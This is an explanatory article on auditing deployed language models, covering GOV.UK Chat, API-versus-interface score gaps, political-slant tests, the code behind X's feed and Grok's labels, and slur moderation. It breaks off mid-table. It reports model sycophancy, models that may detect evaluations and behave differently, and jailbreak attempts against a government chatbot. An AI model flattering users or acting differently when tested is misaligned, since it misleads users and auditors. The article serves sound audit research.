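# Auditing language models used in recommendation, moderation and public decisions

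## What an audit of a deployed language model measures

An audit of a language model is a systematic test of the model, or of a product that contains it, against a stated question or standard. The product's maker, a paid assessor, a regulator or an outsider with an ordinary account can run one. Audits matter more now that language models do work that officials, moderators and search engines used to do. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them for the largest platforms and search engines.

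GOV.UK Chat is a fairly typical product of this kind. The Government Digital Service, which runs the British government's website, launched it in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. Users ask about topics such as childcare support or the State Pension in ordinary words, and the chatbot replies with a short answer and links to official guidance. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) put the app's registered users at 563,000 that month. The chatbot was quietly available for some weeks before the launch, and more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions in that time, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

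The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives an accuracy of 90%, up from 76% at the first benchmark. This figure depends on the scoring rule. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content, and many of the "inaccurate" answers dealt with one part of a question and missed another. A laxer rule would give a higher figure. Declining hard questions can also raise an accuracy score, so the share of questions answered matters too. The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

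### From the model to the product

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a great deal of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. An engineer can use the same model for different jobs by changing what she gives it. She can use it as a moderator by giving it a rule and a post and asking for a label, or as an adviser by giving it a question and perhaps some documents to answer from. She can set it up to summarise in the same way. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes Consult, a tool that sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240.

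A language model can be used for ranking without writing any text. Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues adapted Meta's Llama 3 to turn each LinkedIn member and each post into a list of numbers (*Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models*, 2026). From several million posts, the system selects about 2,000 whose numbers are close to a member's as candidates for that member's feed.

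In each case the model is one component among several. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the others for its chatbot. One filter blocks inappropriate questions. A router classifies each message as a greeting, a request for advice (which the chatbot won't give) or a question that the guidance covers. A search component then finds passages close in meaning to the question and ranks the current, relevant ones higher. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, then writes an answer from those passages, under standing instructions called a system prompt. A second filter checks the answer before the user sees it. If the search misses the right page, a better model won't fix the answer, and a tester who puts the same question directly to Claude won't detect the failure.

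A deployed system combines a model with instructions, filters, search, settings and an interface. Most published tests instead query the model through an API, a connection that lets one program send text to another. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much this changes the results in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent the same questions from nine benchmarks (fixed question sets with a scoring rule) to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the ordinary web page, within seconds of each other and five times each.

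Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, but some individual gaps were far larger. The widest, 28 points, was on a test of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In the test, a model is given two opposite versions of a personal dispute, and the score is how often it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this much more often on the web page than through the API, so an audit through the API would have considerably understated how sycophantic the web version was.

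Wang and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding system prompts that had leaked or circulated publicly. In the five systems where they could test this, the average size of the accuracy gap only went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. They could not confirm that the web page and the API ran the same saved version of each model, so a version mismatch may explain part of the gap. In either case, the API score does not carry over to the product, so the cause matters little to someone auditing it.

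An auditor also can't correct for the difference between ChatGPT and the API by subtracting a fixed amount, because the difference can change between model versions. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to two GPT versions through both ChatGPT and the API. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT asked the user for more information in 76% of runs and the API in 54%. With GPT-5.4, ChatGPT did so in 52% and the API in 77%. The medical content of the responses differed much less between ChatGPT and the API than their manner did.

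### Construct, reliability and validity

The quality that a test is meant to measure is its construct. In an audit of a chatbot's political slant, the construct could be the positions the chatbot endorses when asked, which side's arguments it puts first in a supposedly neutral essay, or how willingly it helps one party's canvasser compared with another's. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that testers should write down an explicit definition before they build the test, as social scientists do with concepts like democracy or ideology. They say AI research tends to jump from a loose idea straight to a set of questions, and then nobody can say exactly what the score measures.

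For some years, researchers usually measured political slant in language models with the Political Compass Test, a web questionnaire of 62 statements. Respondents agree or disagree with each statement, strongly or not, with no neutral option, and are placed on an economic and a social axis. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had given the test to language models, 10 of which had instructed the model to pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, three of the four GPT models they tested gave no usable answers and the fourth gave only one. It seems odd to attribute a political position to a model that states one only when instructed to pick an option.

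They also kept the instruction and changed a word or two in the question. GPT-3.5 then gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. It and a model from the French company Mistral each moved on the chart by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. This is a partial failure of reliability, the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated or reworded. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter throughout, so the test could place them in that quarter but not more precisely.

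Those models are long out of date, but newer models are also sensitive to wording. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages for, against and neutrally about 14 political topics in 16 languages, then calculated where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against. Differences between prompts given to the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, accounted for 88% of the variation in that position. These prompts also varied the genre and the aspect of the topic, so the figure reflects more than paraphrasing. In the remaining 12%, the language of the prompt accounted for about five times as much variation as the choice of model. An auditor who asks one question in English and reports the result as "the model's slant" has therefore mostly measured the effect of that question.

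Averaging over prompts makes the neutral point much more reliable. With ten prompts per combination, its reliability reached 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, so its validity, the degree to which it measures the intended construct, needs separate evidence. Amayuelas and colleagues asked people to rate passages without seeing the method's scores. On single passages, the method's correlation with each rater was between 0.31 and 0.37, while the human raters' correlation with each other was 0.64. When averaged by topic, the method's correlation with the raters rose to between 0.51 and 0.77. I think this is respectable support for claims about topics but weak support for a claim about any one answer.

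Agreement between models cannot replace this kind of check. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) uses a panel of nine models to place political actors in the Middle East. It warns that the models were trained on overlapping data and may make the same errors about the region, so they could agree closely even when they are all wrong.

A test's format can also reduce its validity. Agree-or-disagree items may pick up response bias, for instance a tendency to agree with any statement, which is one reason *Framing the Narrative* (2026) also collects free text. Free-text results, however, can depend on how the prompts are written. Many researchers generate prompts by inserting a topic into a template such as "Write an essay about X". *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared templated prompts with more natural ones written by a language model and found different estimates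 of the same model's stance. The templated prompts led to overstated estimates of its leaning, most visibly when the user was meant to be neutral. Language models serving as judges also picked out the templated prompts as artificial more sharply than people did. A model that detects an evaluation may behave differently in it, though Chalkidis did not test whether the models did so.

Predictive validity is a narrower concept: how well a test score predicts behaviour outside the test. It is often what matters most to an auditor. A slant score has predictive validity if chatbots that score further left on the test also give more left-leaning answers to real voters in the week of an election. Few slant tests come with such evidence. Röttger and colleagues concluded that testers should imitate the use they care about and limit their claims to that use.

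Finally, scoring a model's outputs requires a reference standard, which is the independent answer the auditor compares them with. This is fairly easy to supply for GOV.UK Chat, because official guidance exists and the team can pair test questions with ideal answers. Political slant has no agreed zero point, so an auditor has to borrow one, perhaps from an established voting guide. Amayuelas and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each model only with itself, so readers cannot tell from their numbers whether a model is left or right of anything else.

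Human judgement often fills the gap, but it is an imperfect standard because reviewers disagree. In the test of Consult, two groups of experienced reviewers assigned the same themes only 55% of the time. The tool agreed with one group or the other almost 83% of the time, but it had two chances to match. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added themes, gives a fairer comparison. Consult's lead is smaller on this measure. It scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

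### What the auditor may see

Everything so far concerns inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by how much access the auditor has beyond these. The last column of the table below applies the paper's levels to the example of slant.

| Access level | What the auditor gets | What it can show about slant |
|---|---|---|
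| Black-box | Outputs for any input the auditor chooses | That the system's answers lean, on the questions asked |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probability of each next word | How close the system came to a different answer |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity, and the ability to retrain it | Whether the model represents the user's politics internally, and whether that affects the answer |
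| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, deployment settings, the maker's own test results | Whether an instruction, a filter or a choice of data introduced the lean |

Auditors can establish from a system's outputs that it behaves in a certain way, and its code, weights and settings may show why. Who has to fix what depends on the cause. For example, auditors can look in the published code for X's feed to find out what part the company's model Grok plays in ranking posts.

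Casper and colleagues argue that examining outputs alone is not enough. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors test the ones they think of, and finding no failures there proves little about the rest. Outputs also combine the effects of the system's components, so a good filter can hide the model's faults until someone changes the filter. Finally, a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those without fixing the underlying fault.

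Casper and colleagues use sycophancy towards a user's politics to illustrate the benefit of more access. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect conversations in which the chatbot does not pander to conservatives or liberals, and hope that they are typical. An auditor with the weights could check whether the model's internal activity carries any trace of which side the user is on. If no trace exists, the model cannot tailor its answers to the user's side, which is much stronger evidence than a sample of conversations. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading a network's internals were immature in 2024, and a failure to find a trace may only mean that the search was poor. Companies also worry about leaks, to which Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work on the company's premises or through an interface that runs their analyses without releasing the weights.

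The case for output-only tests is mostly practical. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats them as the minimum for any audit. They require little from the company, work whatever is inside the system, can be repeated by anyone, and give concrete evidence about the actual system, whereas a policy document gives only promises. I don't think this contradicts Casper and colleagues, who are asking what suffices for a rigorous audit. But given the results of Wang and colleagues, the argument should specify that outputs are evidence about the product only when they come from the product itself. Collecting them from the product is slow, and a platform's terms of use may forbid automated queries.

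An older scheme divides audits by what they examine. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed it when ChatGPT was new and auditors were used to software with a single purpose, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model is hard to audit in the same way because its developer cannot know what others will build with it. The scheme has three layers. A governance audit examines who is responsible within the company, how the company manages risk and what records it keeps. A model audit tests the model's abilities and limits before release, and an application audit tests a particular product and follows its effects over time. For GOV.UK Chat, the first two would fall mainly on Anthropic and the third on the Government Digital Service. Each layer's findings were meant to inform the others, so that limits found in the model would guide the tests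 of the product.

### Why a good benchmark score leaves the question open

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed list of questions. An auditor usually wants to know how often a particular product will fail its users in ways that matter to them. For several reasons, the benchmark score does not measure this directly.

The same question can get different answers on different occasions. When Pu and colleagues repeated a health question by the same route, any two answers shared only about 17 or 18% of the web pages they cited. Wording can matter even more, as the slant studies show. The product also changes. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from October 2025, names Claude Sonnet 4 as the model for that year's trial, and the team designed the system to allow switching to newer models. After a switch, an earlier audit result describes a product that nobody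 uses any more. For this reason, Mökander and colleagues distinguished snapshot audits from continuous ones and wanted at least some monitoring to continue after release.

Scale is the other difficulty, and here some arithmetic helps. Both of the following examples are invented.

Suppose an auditor runs 400 trials and the system fails in 20 of them, a rate of 5%. Another 400 trials would probably give a slightly different rate. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 400, or about 1.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval of 5% plus or minus about 2 percentage points. If people use the product 10 million times a day, the true number of daily failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 290,000 to 710,000. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many trials.

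If an auditor runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. A system that fails with probability *p* passes all 1,000 trials with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* = 0.3%. At 10 million uses a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate compatible with no failures in *n* trials is about 3/*n*.

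By this rule, an auditor would need about 3 million trials without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the chatbots or triggering their defences against bots. At that pace, 3 million trials would take nearly seven years.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Asking 100 questions ten times each gives far less information than a thousand independent trials, because the repeats share whatever is peculiar about the question. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the spread in their results stayed the same when they set the models' built-in randomness to zero, which suggests that an auditor with a fixed budget does better to vary the wording than to repeat it. No formula can make the trials resemble real use. If the test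 questions are neater than the ones people type, or are all in English, or leave out desperate and malicious users, the interval around the result will be just as narrow, but it will not describe how the model behaves with its actual users.

In the GOV.UK Chat pilots, people made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and its filters stopped all of them. If those attempts were independent and typical, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 170, by the rule of three. The attempts were probably neither independent nor typical, because people copy tricks that work, and attackers after a national launch may be more practised than the pilots' participants.

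## X's feed: what the published code shows about Grok's part in ranking posts

The source code of a social media feed may show why it favours one kind of post, but companies rarely publish such code and researchers rarely read it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one, an audit of news apps, had inspected source code directly.

Unusually, the social network X has published much of the code behind its "For You" timeline, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts the user doesn't. It first released the code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and a large update in September 2025 added X's own language model, Grok. Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen, used the updated code to find out how much an outsider can learn about a feed from such a release. Researchers may soon face the same question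 with other platforms, because the DSA gives vetted researchers a right to data that could include code.

### Reading the code backwards

The release has about 615,000 lines of code, mostly in Scala and Java, spread over dozens of services. Reading all of it in order would be impractical and would still miss the settings that X keeps outside it. Bekavac and Mayer therefore began with X's help pages and its staff's public posts, and listed the components that X described as live or new. They used these statements only to decide where to look, and based every claim about the code on one fixed version of the code itself. The September 2025 update arrived as a single batch of changes, with 65,319 lines added and 3,195 removed, so they could see exactly what was new.

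Bekavac and Mayer started at the code that assembles the timeline and worked backwards. For each signal that affects a post, they looked for what produces it, then for the source of that component's inputs, and so on. Some searches led to a complete rule in the released code. Others stopped at what they call dead-ends, where the code relies on an outside service, an unreleased module or a setting whose value X supplies when the system runs. They used Claude models to find definitions and trace references between files, and checked the results against the code themselves.

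A release can contain components that are no longer used, so Bekavac and Mayer checked that the pipeline serving the For You timeline reaches a component before assigning it to one of four classes.

| Class | What the release contains | What an auditor can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its values | What the component does | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
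| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | What the component does, but not how strongly | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III: interface only | A call to an outside service or model | That a decision happens, and what signals come back | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
| IV: opaque | A name | That something with this name exists | The internal table of "evergreen" posts |

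### One reply on its way to the timeline

Bekavac and Mayer trace a single post to show how the classes work. The post is a reply by a user whom the viewer does not follow and who has a blue checkmark, which X sells as part of a subscription.

When the viewer opens the app, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. The reply comes in through a component that merges about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Settings outside the code determine which sources run and how many posts each supplies (Class II), and several sources query indexes that X has not released (Class III). The reply must then pass filters that remove duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts that are 48 hours old or older. These rules are all in the code (Class I).

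Next, the system attaches information from outside services (Class III) to the reply: its author's checkmark status, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's annotations.

A ranking model called Navi then predicts how likely the viewer is to do each of 15 things with the post, such as like it, reply to it or repost it. The post's base score is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

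score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₁₅*p*₁₅

Here *p*₁ might be the probability of a like, and *w*₁ the weight X gives it. The weights matter at least as much as the predictions. A 2023 blog post by Messing, which Bekavac and Mayer cite, reported that a reply was then worth 27 likes, or 150 if the post's author engaged with it. In an invented example, suppose the model gives a post a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a reply that the post's author engages with. With a like worth 1, the score is 0.10 + 0.27 + 0.15 = 0.52. Likes supply less than a fifth of the score, even though they are by far the most likely response.

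The September 2025 release sets all 30 such weights to zero. These zeros are placeholders that X replaces when the system runs; if X used them, all posts would tie. The release also includes the range each weight may take, which is slightly informative. For example, the weight on a predicted report to X's moderators can lower a post's score but never raise it.

After the weighted sum, the code multiplies the score by further factors. It multiplies by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the post's author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply. Both apply to the post in the example, so its base score is multiplied by 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. To tie with an original post from an account the viewer follows, it would need a base score about 1.8 times as high, other factors being equal. But 0.75 is also a default that X may override, so the auditor knows that the penalties exist but not how large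 they are in production.

Four filters, if X has switched them on, then remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the system combines the remaining posts with about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and suggested accounts, at positions fixed in the code. One module, a video carousel, relies on a product whose code is entirely missing (Class IV).

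### What Grok contributes

In the September 2025 code, Grok labels posts and Navi ranks them. For each post, the system reads 13 Grok annotations from a store. These include the four labels that the filters use, a low-quality mark, a "slop" score, topic tags, a main category and a political inclination. The annotations can affect what a viewer sees through the filters, as inputs to the ranking model, and through one of the factors that adjust a post's score.

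The annotations and each of the four filters are switched off by default in the code. Like the zero weights, these defaults are weak evidence about the real feed, because X sets the production values elsewhere and can vary them between groups of users.

If the switches are on, an auditor still needs to know what the labels mean, and the release doesn't define "spam", "slop" or "low quality". Grok assigns the labels and the code receives only the result, so she can read how the spam filter treats a post labelled as spam but can't learn what leads Grok to apply that label. She also can't check whether Grok applies it more readily to some kinds of speakers than to others, or how often it mislabels legitimate posts.

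You also can't tell what a label means from its name alone. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Meta's AI agent, Muse. In system files that a third party posted online in September 2026, Muse's "safety blocklist" includes the websites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press. The ordinary meaning of "safety" does little to explain why these sites are blocked.

The political-inclination label has values including left, right and neutral. A comment in the code describes it as a metric that does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input in the release that uses it. The code is therefore not evidence that X ranks posts by their politics.

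However, the code can record how many posts labelled left, right and neutral it serves each time a viewer loads the feed, together with the viewer's user ID. This logging is also off by default. If X turned it on, the logs would over time give a fairly accurate picture of the political leaning of the posts each person sees, which is sensitive information even if it never influences the feed. EU law restricts the processing of data about people's political opinions and bars platforms from using it to target advertisements. The code doesn't show whether anything outside the release uses the counts, for advertising or for training other models.

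### Where the trail leaves the release

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends in code that the For You timeline reaches. Six are in Class III: the two ranking models, the service that scores how well a post matches the viewer's interests, the process that produces Grok's annotations, the IDs of Grok's topic categories, and an index of older videos. Four are in Class IV, including the definitions of Grok's labels and the missing video product. The other three are values that X has left out: the settings for an account's reputation score, the production values of the 30 ranking weights, and the switches that turn Grok's annotations and several other components on or off.

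Bekavac and Mayer conclude from this that the components deciding which posts X filters, and how it ranks the rest, fall into the two least inspectable classes. That is right about the models and the labels but a little too strong overall, since the weights and switches are in Class II. X could publish a list of numbers far more easily than it could explain a neural network, and the list alone would show which behaviour the feed rewards.

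The published code shows only part of how paying for a checkmark affects a post's reach. The March 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Those boosts were gone by 2025, but the author's checkmark status still goes into the ranking model. The model may have learned to raise posts from authors with checkmarks, lower them or ignore the checkmark. An auditor could find out by scoring matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off, if she had the model. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because the checkmark misleads users about who is verified, but the decision did not concern ranking.

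X keeps a table of "evergreen" posts, and the 2025 code adds several channels that can fetch evergreen posts and videos for the timeline, including one that works across national borders. All of these channels are off by default. Readers of the release can't tell who or what decides that a post is evergreen, so they can't tell whether the table is just a technical convenience or a way to give chosen content extra reach.

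The release still contains parts of the 2023 system that the 2025 timeline no longer uses. This unused code refers to 36 parameters that the release doesn't define, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and a rule that helped checkmarked authors reach people who don't follow them. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that, without a check for unused code, their search would have wrongly reported these parameters as missing settings of the live feed. They found all 36, with their default values, in the July 2023 version of the code.

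### From the code to the running feed

All these findings describe the released code. Bekavac and Mayer can't tell which parts of it were active in production, how often a given filter removed a post, or what difference any of it made to users. Even the check for unused code relies on the pipelines listed in the release, which may not match the ones X runs. Elon Musk, X's owner, said in 2023 that the algorithm changes every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited has had two substantial updates since it was first published.

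Tests of the feed's behaviour can supply some of what the published code leaves out. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 randomly selected X users by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues. A survey measured how much each user cared about 19 values, from humility to hedonism, on a scale that psychologists have long used. The team then scored posts on the same values in each user's For You feed and "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts the user follows. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the For You feed than posts that fitted them.

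Epstein and colleagues attribute the skew to engagement. People often respond to posts that annoy them, and the system treats the response as a sign of interest. This explanation fits the weighted sum, because a predicted reply adds the same amount whether the viewer is delighted or furious. But the Following and For You feeds differ in where their posts come from as well as in how X orders them, so comparing them can't show whether the skew arises when the system picks posts from strangers, when it scores posts, or at both points.

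Nor can the study isolate Grok's effect. Stanford HAI published its account in August 2026 but gives no date for the data, which may come from before or after Grok entered the feed. Other behavioural studies are clearly older. Bekavac and Mayer list four that appeared before the September 2025 release:

- Twitter's own researchers studied seven countries, and in six of them the algorithm gave the mainstream right a bigger boost than the left.
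- Researchers who set up test accounts during the 2024 US presidential campaign saw the default timelines of these accounts lean to the right.
- An observational study concluded that posts with low credibility got extra reach from the algorithm.
- A randomised experiment found that ranking by engagement amplified emotional posts and hostility towards the other political side.

None of these can be evidence about the code that X released in September 2025, but an auditor could look for the causes of the effects they report. For instance, if new accounts get a right-leaning timeline, she would want to know whether the lean is already in the 1,700 candidates or appears only after scoring. To find out, she would need the system's internal logs as well as the code.

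### What the 2026 releases changed

X has changed the feed since publishing the code that Bekavac and Mayer read. According to Social Media Today, Musk has described the feed as "purely AI" driven since November 2025, two months after that code came out. On 20 January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a separate repository, and Musk promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Bekavac and Mayer stayed with the older code because X's help pages still referred to it and they had already started. That is reasonable for a test of their method, but their findings about particular components may not hold for the feed people use now.

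Grok's part is also different in the new system. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the documentation for the new code, describes a single "Grok-based transformer" that ranks everything. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, and engineers adapted this one from the published code of Grok-1, an early version of Grok. A ranking model built on Grok-1's design predicts what a user will do with a post, as Navi did. It does not need to read and assess the post as the chatbot would, or as a model must to label a post as slop. The statement that Grok ranks the feed could therefore be true of the network's design without showing how much Grok's assessments of content affect the ranking.

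The most useful release, on 13 August 2026, added the working weights and the code that filters posts (Antipov 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). According to the article's headline, copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the new ranking model predicts about sixty actions instead of 15. The system still multiplies each action's probability by a weight and adds up the results. An auditor can now work out which predicted actions the published formula rewards, and by how much. In the audit's terms, X has moved the ranking weights from Class II to Class I, provided that the feed uses the published values.

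X also began testing a tool that shows users any labels on their posts or accounts that might limit their visibility. Social Media Today quotes the company's aim that people should be able to "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach". Users could not learn from the 2025 code whether they had been labelled. The tool gives them that information, but to contest a label they would also need to know the criteria for applying it.

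According to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, the material X still holds back includes the prompts for the system that labels content, the ranking model's trained weights and several severity cutoffs. The guide is weak evidence by itself, but *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, also raises a general doubt about whether publishing part of the code makes Grok's role any clearer. The trained weights, which are separate from the sixty weights in the formula, determine the probabilities, so an auditor can't calculate a real post's score without them.

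Publishing code cannot prove that X runs the same system. TechNews reported in *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) that Musk promised in July 2026 to open the whole codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the live system matches it. Such a check would be more useful than another few hundred thousand lines of code. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

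### The case for holding something back

Bekavac and Mayer name two legitimate reasons for a platform not to publish everything. Ranking methods are trade secrets, and full disclosure of moderation rules would help manipulators evade them. A spammer who knows the exact threshold of a spam filter can write posts that stay just below it. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* raised the worry about gaming in 2023, when the code was first released. Much of the informal commentary on the 2025 update was advice on how to get more reach, so people do read the code with gaming in mind.

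These reasons are strong for withholding a spam filter's thresholds, but weak for withholding the definition of a political label that supposedly affects nothing, or the switch that turns on its logging. X also weakened the case for keeping the ranking weights secret by publishing them in August. Even where settings are too sensitive to publish, a vetted researcher could inspect them under a duty of confidentiality, as an accountant inspects a company's books.

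Bekavac and Mayer list what such a researcher should ask for. For Grok, they want documentation of its prompts, its training objectives and its measured accuracy on each label, which would move the annotations from Class III to Class II. The production values of the weights and switches would move other components from Class II to Class I. They also want X to mark which code the live product uses, so that auditors don't have to work it out. X should update the release in step with production, so that auditors can date their findings. For the political label, they also ask for a sample of stored annotations and a list of the systems that receive the logs.

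In the 2025 code, Grok labels each post once and the system stores the label, so every later decision about that post depends on one run of the model. Unlike X's older classifiers, a language model may give a different result when run on the same post again. An auditor with Grok's weights and prompts could therefore rerun it, get a different label, and be unable to tell whether the original was typical. She needs the label X actually used, and ideally several fresh runs to compare with it.

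Other platforms are also bringing language models into their recommendation systems. LinkedIn uses Llama 3 to select posts, and on Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising. Bekavac and Mayer quote this as a sign that the problems of auditing X will spread. They could carry out their audit only because X chose to publish its code. If a platform does not, outside researchers will have to get the code, settings and stored labels through the DSA or a similar law, or go back to inferring causes from what appears in the feed.

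## Content moderation: how language models judge reclaimed slurs

Content moderation means deciding whether a post breaks a platform's rules and what to do if it does. X's published code showed what the feed can do with a post that Grok has labelled as spam or unsafe, but not how well Grok assigns those labels. When researchers can query a model directly, they can measure how well it labels posts by comparing its labels with people's judgments.

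Reclaimed slurs are hard for language models to judge because members of the targeted group sometimes use a slur among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship, while the same word from an outsider may be an attack. A model that can't distinguish these uses will flag posts by the people that rules against slurs are meant to protect.

### From trained classifiers to written policies

For years, platforms filtered text with classifiers. Annotators labelled thousands of posts as hateful or harmless, and engineers trained a model to reproduce the labels. The model learned the platform's rules only from those labels, so when the rules changed, the platform had to label posts again and retrain the model.

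Perspective API was a widely used classifier of this kind. A team at Google released it in 2017, and any site could send it a comment and get back scores from 0 to 1 for qualities such as toxicity. By 2021 it was processing about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. On the support forum of Discourse, a forum software company, the advice to Perspective users is to switch to a general language model.

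A platform can write its policy in ordinary words in a language model's prompt and ask the model whether a post breaks it. A new rule takes effect as soon as someone edits the prompt. But no written policy covers every case, and the outcome in the remaining cases depends on the model's training.

Meta's newer moderation tools are built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI did half of the company's content review by June 2026. Meta plans for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year, according to Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Smaller systems often combine old and new methods.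 At the delivery company DoorDash, fast models filter out the obvious cases and a language model scores the rest (Pereira, 2026, *SafeChat*).

Meta (2026) says its new systems can adapt to slang, code words and "niche subcultures". It gives test results for scams and sexual solicitation, but none for slang.

### An audit with three slurs

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts, with Perspective as a baseline. A hundred posts contain the n-word, a hundred the f-word (here the slur against gay men) and a hundred the b-word. At least five annotators from the community concerned had judged each post for an earlier study. Chance and Chang used the majority judgment as the reference standard, which classified about 59% of the posts as reclaimed and the rest as derogatory.

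Chance and Chang began with the written policies of the four systems made for moderation. None of these policies deals clearly with reclaimed slurs.

- LlamaGuard 3, from Meta, returns "safe" or "unsafe" and one of 14 hazard categories. Its hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which on a fair reading leaves out reclaimed use.
- ShieldGemma, from Google, reads a policy and returns the probability that a post violates it. The policy prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group.
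- OpenAI's Omni-Moderation scores posts on published categories such as hate and harassment, but OpenAI doesn't publish the score at which a post counts as a violation.
- WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, returns yes-or-no answers about whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. Its documentation lists hate speech without defining it.

The other four are the general models GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama. Chance and Chang gave these a short prompt that asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, which of eight uses it had (such as quotation or sarcasm), and why. They then repeated the test with a longer prompt that defined all the terms, a step they call steering. For ShieldGemma, they instead added to the policy a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation.

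Raw agreement with the annotators would be a misleading score here. A program that printed "reclaimed" for every post, without reading any, would agree with them 59% of the time. Chance and Chang therefore also used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if the system assigned the same proportion of each label at random. For the program that always prints "reclaimed", both are 0.59 and kappa is 0. If a system calls 59% of posts reclaimed and agrees with the annotators on 66% of all posts, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.59² + 0.41² = 0.52, so its kappa is about 0.14 / 0.48, or 0.3.

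Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word. For the f-word, it was positive in some model families and negative in others. For the n-word, only Llama 3.1 had a value above zero, at 0.04.

The table gives the main results by system. F1, the score used earlier for the Consult tool, falls when a system misses reclaimed uses of slurs or wrongly labels other uses as reclaimed.

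| System | Match with the annotators' labels | Effect of the definitions on F1 | Accuracy on the eight uses, short prompt → definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Highest F1 of the general models | Rose | 35% → 40% |
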